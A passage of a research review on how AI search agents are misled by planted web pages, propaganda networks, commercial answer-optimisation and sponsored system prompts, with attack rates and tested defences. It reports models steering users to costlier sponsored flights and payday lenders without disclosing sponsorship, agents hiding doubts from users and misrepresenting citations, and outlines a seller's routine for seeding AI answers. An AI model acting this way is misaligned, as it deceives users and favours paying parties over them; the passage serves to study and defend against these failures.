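The harm was greatest for users who would accept the first suggestion. Gemma's top choice broke at least one of the user's firm requirements in 76% of cases with a misleading page, up from 17% with the truthful one. But its top three still included at least one of the best-matching products 68% of the time, down from 71%, so a user who compared all three could often have found a good one.

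### How well defences work

Chen and colleagues instructed three of the weaker models to examine sources and to look for two or three independent ones before accepting a claim. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7 and from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Citation chains worked on Gemini about as well as before, and requiring several sources does little to stop an attacker who has planted several.

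The software around the model could help or hurt. Running the models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up lowered the overall rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax. On Gemini, it raised the success rate of forged authority from 27% to 59%, for reasons the researchers didn't establish.

In tests by Bi and colleagues, agents successfully checked a claim against another source in about 2% of cases without a warning about poisoned evidence and 17% with one. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed between 17% and 33% of the fake brands it saw, depending on how they were presented. The warning made all ten agents' answers somewhat less useful and increased the text they processed by about a quarter on average. Letting a model reason before answering also helped in the two models on which the researchers tested this.

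The best defence in SafeGEO made the agent list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. As the table shows, this still left the misleading pages far more effective than truthful ones. Asking the agent to justify its choices with citations was unreliable, since it can cite misleading pages too. With this defence, two of the three models ranked the promoted product in the top three slightly more often.

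Zhang and colleagues tried blocking deep-research agents from all user-written sites. This stopped planted comments and barely changed an automatic score for report quality, which fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The score may not reflect much of what is lost, such as a customer's account of trying to cancel a subscription. Software that looks for unnatural writing did poorly because the planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts.

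A more direct approach is to trace where each claim came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a grader that groups an agent's sources by their "evidence root", where the support for a claim originated. Ten articles that repeat one press release then count as one source. Source reliability labels could also help, if agents take them into account.

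Metales and colleagues tested a filter that groups related reports and shows the model only one from each group. With exact copies, the share of planted lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. It fell to 14% with reworded copies and to 34% with reworded copies that contained invented details. The filter reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points.

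Counting each source once can also discard useful evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and compared their answers with the exact probabilities. When reports from the same source made separate errors, each one added information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once almost perfectly, and their answers became less accurate. When the reports were exact copies, the same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate. An agent therefore needs to know how its sources are related before deciding how much to discount them.

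None of these methods reliably catches publishers who secretly coordinate without copying one another, as the florist does by writing three separate pages under three names. Metales and colleagues describe this as an open problem. The signed records of authorship that Marchal and colleagues propose could expose the common author, but only if agents gave less weight to unsigned pages. That would also disadvantage the many honest small businesses whose pages would be unsigned.

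## Whether agents weigh the reliability of their sources

Most of the planted recommendations were for products that didn't exist, so the agents had no prior knowledge to check them against. Factual questions allow a stricter test, because a model can often answer them correctly without searching. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents abandoned correct answers when their search results were wrong.

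### Giving up a correct answer

The researchers asked 14 models 418 factual questions and let them search the web repeatedly. Another model rewrote the search results to support a preselected wrong answer before the agent saw them. The adoption rate measures how often an agent gave the wrong answer as its own after seeing it. Adopting the answer can be reasonable, since people use search to learn things they don't know, so the researchers also report an override rate, which counts only questions that the model could answer correctly without searching.

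When the wrong answer was plausible, models adopted it 68.0% of the time on average, and the average override rate was 56.4%. Stronger models did only slightly better. On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%. All 14 models in the main test correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth before searching, but several switched to Albert II afterward.

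The agents were more likely to adopt an answer that made sense. For a question about the German chancellor, the altered results could give Olaf Scholz, who used to hold the office, or an invented person, or the number 11. Across all the questions, agents adopted plausible answers like Scholz 68.0% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for invented or absurd answers and 12.6% for answers that belonged to a different question, like 11. So agents filter claims to some extent, but not well, since they still adopted about one in eight answers that belonged to a different question.

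The test was harsh because the rewriting removed the correct answer from the results of every search, so the agent had no truthful page to find. An agent that sees the same claim on several sites has some reason to doubt its memory, especially if the answer might have changed since its training. But the override rate was also about 54% for facts that never change, so caution about outdated knowledge can't explain most of the result.

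Agents also rarely shared their doubts with users. When the larger of two Qwen reasoning models adopted a plausible wrong answer from search, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 59% of the time, but none of its final answers warned the user. Across all models, about 5% of the answers that adopted a wrong search result contained a warning, and three quarters of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

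### What source labels change

The most direct way to test whether agents weigh reliability is to tell them how reliable a source is. Yang and colleagues labeled every altered search result and instructed six models to consider the label when choosing what to believe.

| Label on the search results | Average adoption of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
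| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| High reliability | 74.9% |
| Low reliability | 70.3% |

The agents treated Reuters and a discussion forum almost identically as sources. The Reuters label slightly lowered adoption compared with having no label, which suggests that the instruction to think about sources had more effect than the source's name. The labels "low" and "high" had the clearest effect. Adoption was lower under "low" than under "high" in all six models, but only by four or five percentage points. Without the instruction, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect.

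The agents adopted the wrong answer about equally often whether the page's score was 0.95, 0.50 or 0.10. An agent that took the scores at face value would have treated these cases differently. Suppose it is 80% sure that a florist closes at 5 p.m., a page gives the time as 6 p.m., and one of the two is right. If a score of 0.95 means that the page is right 95% of the time, the probability of 6 p.m. rises from 20% to 83%, and the agent should change its answer. With a score of 0.50, the page carries no information and the probability stays at 20%. With a score of 0.10, it falls to about 3%. The agent should keep its answer in both of these cases.

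All the results for a question carried the same label, though, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do if a page labelled Reuters contradicted one labelled Reddit. An agent that knew nothing about the subject also had only the results to answer from, although it could have said that it was unsure. And because the results kept their original web domains, an agent could easily have dismissed a label that contradicted the address above it.

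Other remedies were also weak. Telling the six models to check conflicting results with further searches lowered adoption of wrong results from 75.4% to 70.0% and did not reduce accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Training three models to prefer resisting wrong results over accepting them reduced adoption by one to five percentage points.

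### Appearance, relevance and truth

On the real web, an unreliable page usually shows it in several ways at once. It may look amateurish, wander off the subject and contain errors. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, separated these signs by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one page for each search. They could then vary three properties independently:

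- **Trustworthiness** is whether the page looks credible, whatever it claims. An untrustworthy page had suspicious-looking content and an address from a list of misleading and fake websites.
- **Relevance** is whether the page addresses the agent's search. An irrelevant page was accurate but answered a different question.
- **Factuality** is whether the claims are true. A page that failed on this had severe factual errors but looked credible and stayed on the subject.

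The researchers tested 12 systems on 400 questions, varying one of the three properties at a time and keeping the other two perfect. The table shows averages across the 12 systems. "No answer" includes agents that said they didn't know, ran out of searches or failed to finish properly. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Pages the agent received | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
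| Good in every respect | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| All untrustworthy in appearance | 57% | 19% | 25% |
| All irrelevant | 18% | 37% | 46% |
| All factually wrong | 17% | 49% | 34% |

False pages caused the most wrong answers. Irrelevant pages reduced the number of correct answers just as much, but agents more often responded to them by giving no answer. A false page that fits the question is harder to reject than a true but irrelevant one, and it is the kind a dishonest publisher would write.

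The untrustworthy pages produced no more wrong answers than the good ones, partly because the experiment gave them true content. An agent that ignored the warning signs and believed these pages got the right answer. Whether agents noticed the signs therefore matters more than how often they were wrong. Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, gave the correct answer about 80% of the time whether the pages looked respectable or disreputable. GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort responded to the signs by searching for better pages, and the share of questions on which it used up its 100 searches rose from 32% to 63%. The hopeful argument depends on this kind of caution, although here it only led the agent to give fewer correct answers.

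Rousseau and colleagues didn't test false pages at disreputable addresses, the combination that matters most in practice. An agent that barely reacts to a disreputable address when the page is true probably won't react much when the page is false, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The systems tested were also fairly weak by late-2026 standards, since the strongest was GPT-5 mini and the open models had at most 8 billion parameters.

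Agents are easiest to mislead when they don't already know the answer, which is also when people most need them to search. On questions from HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, GPT-5 mini with medium effort answered 60% correctly when it had only false pages to read, close to the 66% it answered correctly without searching. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks about obscure combinations of facts, it knew almost none of the answers, and its score fell nearly to zero when it had only false pages.

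### One false article among thousands

In these experiments, truthful pages were often scarce or missing. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested agents when truthful pages were plentiful. They generated four miniature internets containing thousands of linked articles, on sites of varying credibility, and wrote 587 questions about them. They removed any question that a strong model could answer without tools, so that agents would need the articles.

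In the standard version, search results were ranked by how well each article matched the query. In the adversarial version, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search's results. They tailored it to the question and added convincing details, such as invented statistics and names of studies. Everything else stayed available, and agents could search and read almost without limit.

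| Model | Accuracy in the standard version | Accuracy with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

People who tried a sample of the questions from one miniature internet scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small, but the gap is so large that a larger sample would probably not reverse it.

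GPT-5 was free to check further, but its average number of searches and page reads barely changed, from 6.45 to 6.61. Its stated confidence also didn't fall as much as it should have, and the average gap between that confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 30 to 64 percentage points.

A single false page did far more damage in the Synthetic Web than in SearchGEO, where one page of forged authority won an endorsement 14% of the time on average. The Synthetic Web tested older models, whose training data couldn't have covered its invented world. Perhaps developers have also made models less likely to accept product recommendations than dates and statistics, since people who publish praise for a product have an obvious motive.

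The two experiments also seem to conflict on the effect of rank. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents treat a high position in the results as a sign that a page is reliable. But they tested only the top position, so the damage may have come from the article itself, which fitted the question unusually well. In SearchGEO, the position of the planted pages made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, so the article itself seems the more likely cause. Rank should still matter when results run to many pages, because an agent may never open the low-ranked ones.

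Shah and Ozgur gave the agents no instructions about judging sources, and they acknowledge that a commercial product with a separate checking step might do better. They tested models from 2024 and 2025. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared by 2026.

### Sources on the real web

Each of these experiments used altered or invented pages. Researchers have also examined what AI systems cite when nobody interferes with their search results.

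*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was about to hold a referendum on reopening membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from a collection of about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

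Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the answers from the collection. Einarsson and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but an article in the collection only as outdated, because editors had already approved it. The 35% is still informative by itself. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and reviewers' comments most often complained about partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Most flags reflect one reviewer's judgement, and reviewers flagged only about a tenth of the web sources cited.

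An answer can be accurate even when its source is poor. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 85% of those from the web and 89% of those from the collection to be factually accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Web answers with flagged sources also read about as well as the others, so a user couldn't have spotted the poor sources from the writing.

Answers based on the approved collection, which dated from 2011 to 2013, addressed the question in only 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for answers based on the web. When the collection lacked the necessary information, the answers usually stated this. That is more useful than a confident guess, but a closed collection, like the over-rejection in SearchGEO, excludes honest new sources.

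A softer approach is to recommend good sources without requiring them. The service's instructions listed trusted sites and told the model to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages. In a separate test, including the list raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%. This was a small improvement, like the one from the reliability labels.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem on a much larger scale. They put 11,200 questions from 28 online expert communities to ten models from five providers, then checked 761,495 citations against the cited pages. They scored each citation on whether that type of source suited the subject (a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one) and whether the model's sentence matched what the source said.

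By these standards, 27.1% of citations were to an unsuitable type of source and 30.6% misrepresented the page they cited. For most models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in fields where bad advice does the most harm, such as medicine and finance, as in other fields. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of responses contained at least one citation that failed a check.

No model did well on both measures. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. An agent can therefore cite a reputable page for a claim the page doesn't contain, which makes the claim more credible by attaching the publisher's name to it.

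The type of source is a proxy for reliability. A doctor's careful blog would count as unsuitable for a medical question, while a careless government page would pass. The categories also don't separate pages written by people from pages generated by AI. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses, and forums were especially likely to block retrieval, so they expect the true failure rates to be higher. A language model made the individual judgements, though it agreed well with human reviewers on a sample.

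Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation between models in how suitable their sources were. That figure is rough because there were only about two models per provider, but larger models and models that reasoned for longer chose much the same kinds of source as other models from the same provider. The most likely reason is that a provider's models share a search system, which determines what they can read. If so, better reasoning may do little for source quality unless the provider also improves its search.

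For one medical question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. The choice of source affects which publisher gets the credit and perhaps the visitor. A publisher of careful advice might therefore gain readers from one company's agents and none from another's, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

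## Propaganda and marketing written for AI systems

The hopeful argument depends on publishers responding to AI readers mostly by supplying accurate information. Marketers and pro-Kremlin propagandists both write for AI systems on a large scale, and researchers have tested how well this works.

### The Pravda network

The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, had published some 3.6 million articles by early 2025. A later count, quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), gives about 182 sites aimed at 74 countries, with stories taken from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, argues that the network is "grooming" language models, which means publishing false claims in bulk so that they enter the models' training data or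 search results.

In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep. According to Euronews (2025), the claim came from a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. According to The Decoder, Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March but then began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site.

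A chatbot's answer to one question is weak evidence of its overall reliability. Claude was one of the six that repeated the Grosu story as fact, but across the August test it repeated only 10% of false claims, the lowest rate of the ten. Pi had the highest rate, at 57%, and the average was 35%, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

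NewsGuard attributes the rise in false claims to web search. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because they could now look up recent events, but they were searching a web that propagandists had seeded. Assuming every answer either repeated the claim, refuted it or declined to respond, the share of refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%, so chatbots became more useful as well as more misleading. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average false-claim rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

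### Why the audits disagree

Other researchers think NewsGuard overstates the network's influence. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard's March 2025 report on Pravda didn't include the full set of questions, relied on obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

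Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Nearly all these citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, or topics on which reliable sources have published little, and they see little evidence of successful grooming.

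The two explanations overlap, however. A propagandist who invents an event also creates a data void, because reliable outlets rarely write about things that didn't happen. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of such stories, including the false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When researchers asked Mistral Large about the claim eight times, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

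The largest study has the most reassuring results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The answers seldom aligned with Kremlin narratives, and did so even less often when the questions came from ordinary news. A smaller study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), examined 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions.

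| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |
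| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Under 10% |

GDI's figures look worse than the others partly because they include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining differences. A chatbot will seldom give propaganda in answer to general questions about the war, but it is much more likely to when someone has just seen a fabricated story and asks whether it is true, because only the propagandists have written about that story.

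Openly Russian sources may matter more than the covert Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions.

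These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main reason. The rate didn't rise before the election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants select sources. The answers were generally factual but rarely labeled a source as state-owned. A Russian-speaking voter could therefore get accurate answers and still come to see the Kremlin's outlets as ordinary news.

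Blocking known propaganda sites only partly solves the problem. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one answer, down from 30 of 34. But the list barely changed how many answers agreed with the false claim. The sample is small, but Copilot's switch to VK posts shows one way a claim can get around such a list.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with ordinary search engines, which the reports about fake shops did not do. In July, NPR worked with NewsGuard to ask six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots refuted the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They left it completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though a search engine was counted as failing only if every relevant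 link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to refute the falsehood, while Google's usually succeeded. In the Pew survey, more Americans read such summaries than used chatbots to search, so a chatbot's good score may not reflect what most people see.

### Which changes make a page more visible

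Marketers want AI systems to mention a product rather than a political claim, but they also need to get a page into the answer. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One, measured how well various changes to a page achieve this. For each question, a model wrote an answer from five pages, one of which the researchers had rewritten. The score is the share of the answer that cites that page, with more weight on earlier sentences. An unaltered page scored about 20 out of 100, as expected with five pages.

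| Change to the page | Score with gpt-oss-120b | Score with Llama 3.3 70B | Does it also help readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.2 | – |
| Adding statistics | 23.1 | 22.4 | Yes, if they are real |
| Adding quotations | 22.0 | 22.6 | Yes, if they are real |
| Citing sources | 21.7 | 21.4 | Yes, if the sources support the claims |
| Using simpler language | 22.0 | 21.3 | Yes |
| Adopting an authoritative tone | 21.0 | 21.0 | No |
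| Repeating keywords | 20.5 | 21.7 | No |
| Presenting a balanced view | 19.4 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Combination chosen by a trained model | 32.6 | 29.6 | Depends on the combination |

These results partly support the hopeful argument. Adding statistics raised a page's score by 11% to 15%, while an authoritative tone raised it by only 4% to 5%. So a florist who publishes how long their bouquets last would gain more than one who only sounds confident. Balance helped less, and with one of the models it slightly reduced the page's visibility.

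But a florist can also raise the score with an invented statistic, which takes almost no effort. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that honest and malicious optimisers pursue the same goal under different constraints. Honest optimisers make true information clearer and easier to find, while malicious ones are also willing to use fabricated statistics, fake endorsements and prompt injections.

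Competition makes this harder for honest publishers. All five pages share one answer, so when one page gains, another loses. Sourirajan and colleagues note that each change becomes less effective as more competitors adopt it. Once every florist has added real statistics, a dishonest florist can get ahead by inventing more impressive figures.

### The trade in China

On 15 March 2026, a Chinese consumer rights broadcast exposed companies that fabricated promotional content to influence AI answers (Cheng, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, 2026). Chatbots had recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) classes the case as an incident because the false recommendations had already misled consumers.

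The OECD entry describes the practice as poisoning training data, as National Trading Standards did with the fake shoe shops. But Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the Beijing Youth Daily that people should first establish whether the problem arose in training or when the model looked up material. Lian compares the second case to giving the model a doctored reference room. If many apparent sources repeat a claim in a tidy format, the model may summarise it as a consensus. The planted pages worked the same way in controlled tests.

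The exposure didn't end the trade and brought it to more people's attention, according to the Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). Sellers changed their language. Some that had offered to influence AI answers now offered to improve how accurately models understood a brand. The service itself follows a routine:

1. The client chooses which AI systems to target.
2. The seller works out what customers might ask and prepares articles that answer those questions.
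3. The seller publishes the articles through selected channels.
4. The seller asks the AI systems the same questions before and after. If the brand now appears with the expected description, the seller has basically delivered.

That definition of delivery rewards favourable mentions whether or not they are true. Many clients are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns and that AI systems are unlikely to mention unprompted. An honest newcomer therefore has good reason to buy the service, and banning it would protect established brands as well as consumers. Makers of health products and cosmetics are also keen buyers, partly because their profit margins are high and their industry standards are immature.

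China has responded with rules for the trade instead of a ban. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes voluntary standards for how sellers measure visibility, write contracts, set prices and avoid manipulation. Because the standards are voluntary, they will probably influence mainly the sellers who already want to look respectable.

Existing law covers the clearest abuses. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that publishing true information to win AI recommendations is normal competition, even when a company repeats it often. Invented rankings and expert reviews can break China's laws on advertising and unfair competition, and a regulator wouldn't necessarily have to prove that any AI system had cited them. This matters because a particular article's effect is hard to prove when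 the same question can produce a different recommendation each time.

The difficult case is a campaign that misleads through selection and repetition, though no single statement in it is plainly false. Chen and Zhu would judge the campaign as a whole and divide liability according to what each party controlled and knew. An AI provider would be neither automatically liable for everything it cites nor automatically exempt. Chen and Zhu also point out that deleting the original article isn't enough, since AI answers can still draw on copies on other sites.

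AI companies have their own reasons to act against manipulation. Xun Kong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced on 17 October that its new search service would filter out manipulation of AI answers, though the announcement doesn't show that the filter catches everything. According to Xun Kong, the trade in influencing AI answers is popular because AI systems have become so capable, but some of its profit depends on their poor judgement. Better models would then drive out the dishonest part of the trade.

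### Disclosure and concentration

Wen, Zhang and colleagues worry about the influence of promotional content even when it is accurate. An advert on a search page is labelled, but a promotional article that a chatbot uses as evidence usually isn't, and the chatbot then presents the seller's argument as its own reasoning. This puts companies that advertise openly at a disadvantage, because customers may believe a hidden advert that they would discount if it were labelled.

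Their second concern is that a few AI systems now direct the attention of very many people. Such a system typically reads only the highest-ranked pages. If it reads five, a florist's page that moves from sixth to fifth place starts to shape the answer for everyone who asks. In a small test, the researchers reworded 30 questions without changing their meaning and put both versions to seven models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini models changed which websites they cited every time. A single page is therefore an unreliable investment, which may be why optimisation companies publish many variants for different wordings of a question.

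They propose that AI systems label an answer when its sources show clear commercial signs, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags in the page's code. They would also let users see alternative evidence and have auditors put the same questions to AI systems repeatedly, at an estimated cost of $50 to $300 per audit. They discuss the objection that labels will sometimes be wrong and make people distrust accurate information. Relying only on clear signs should keep such errors rare.

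Labels would also miss the worst offenders, the businesses that hide their sponsorship. A florist could avoid the label and look independent by leaving the sponsorship tag off its article. Labels could therefore increase the reward for hiding a payment unless AI companies also penalise hidden promotion, as the researchers recommend.

### Filtering out pages written for models

AI search has made some older forms of manipulation less effective. Chen, Hong and colleagues (*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, 2026) tested tricks on AI search engines that website owners have long used to deceive ordinary ones. According to a summary of the results by Li, Shao and colleagues (*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, 2026), the search stage removed this spam, but content aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked.

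Li, Shao and colleagues then tried to build a defence against such content. In each set of ten web pages, they rewrote one page with one of seven optimisation methods. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, so fact-checking couldn't identify them. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a supporting source.

| Defence | Average attack success rate, five models |
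|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 50.0% |
| Written warning about manipulated sources | 47.0% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% |

GEO Defender works in two stages. First, a small model learns to rank the original version of a page, and other relevant pages, above the rewritten version. Then the model that writes the answer receives written lessons that another model has drawn from earlier successes and failures. The researchers built the defence from 36 examples of three optimisation methods, and it also worked against the four methods that weren't in the examples. Answer quality barely changed, and the models used slightly more of the other pages than they did without a defence.

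The 50.3% overstates the harm somewhat, since a model might have used many of these pages before anyone rewrote them. A more important problem is that the defence can't detect why someone rewrote a page. The researchers write that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not in method. A florist that hires an editor to make accurate information easier to use could lose its place along with one that is trying to manipulate the model. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, because it counts every rewritten page as an attack. But a defence that removes the advantage of rewriting would also save honest florists from having to pay for it.

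### Which sites AI crawlers may read

Some publishers write for AI systems, but others are blocking them. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically, and a website can use a file called robots.txt to specify which parts of the site they may read. Compliance is voluntary, though earlier research found that major AI crawlers generally follow these instructions.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The files listed an average of 15.5 AI crawlers on reputable sites and fewer than one on misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly, since only 23% of reputable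 sites barred an AI crawler in September 2023.

The crawlers that matter most for agents are those that fetch a page when a user asks a question. By May 2025, about 45% of reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's crawler of this kind, while no more than 5% of misinformation sites barred any single AI crawler. Suppose a search finds eight reputable pages and two misleading ones. If the agent can't open 45% of the reputable pages and 5% of the misleading ones, it can read an average of 4.4 reputable pages and 1.9 misleading ones, so the misleading share rises from 20% to about 30%.

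The real effect may be smaller. Sites can also refuse a crawler's requests outright, and about a quarter of each group did so when the researchers tested Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The researchers didn't check what the crawlers collected or what AI companies used. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism points out in Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers* that developers filter and weigh their data, and could identify untrustworthy sites much as the researchers did.

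Filtering can remove misleading pages, but it can't supply reliable ones that publishers block crawlers from reading. If the careful outlets covering a subject all block an agent's crawler, the agent faces a data void even though people can easily read about the subject.

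## Agents whose providers are paid by sellers

An agent that is not fooled by countdown timers or fake reviews could still pick the wrong florist if that florist pays the agent's provider. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when the company that runs them has this kind of conflict of interest.

### The sponsored-flight experiment

Researchers from Princeton University and the University of Washington had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and each model chose between two similar flights. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, on an airline that sponsored the website, cost $1,200 to $1,500.

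The sponsorship was described in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any customer writes to it. In one version the company asked the model to prioritise displaying the sponsors' flights, in another it asked the model to guide customers towards buying them, and in a third it said that its guidelines recommended favouring them. No version required the model to recommend a sponsor, and the wording made no statistically significant difference.

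Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. The first column of figures below shows this rate for five of them. The other two columns come from a second experiment, in which the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. They cover only the answers in which the model mentioned the sponsored flight, and the ranges reflect different customers and reasoning settings.

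| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably than the customer's choice | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor least but almost never mentioned the sponsorship. The instructions neither asked for disclosure nor forbade it. Across all models, 65% of answers that brought up the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops.

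In a third experiment, the system prompt asked models to promote two payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when necessary for the user's benefit. The users were short of money for expenses such as rent or a brother's insulin. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of answers, while every other model did so in at least 60%.

### How wealth and reasoning changed the advice

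Since the flights were otherwise similar, Wu and colleagues judged the customer's interest by price. In a follow-up, they told the models how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website would earn. They measured the customer's loss as the extra cost divided by the customer's wealth, and the website's gain as the commission rate times the ticket price.

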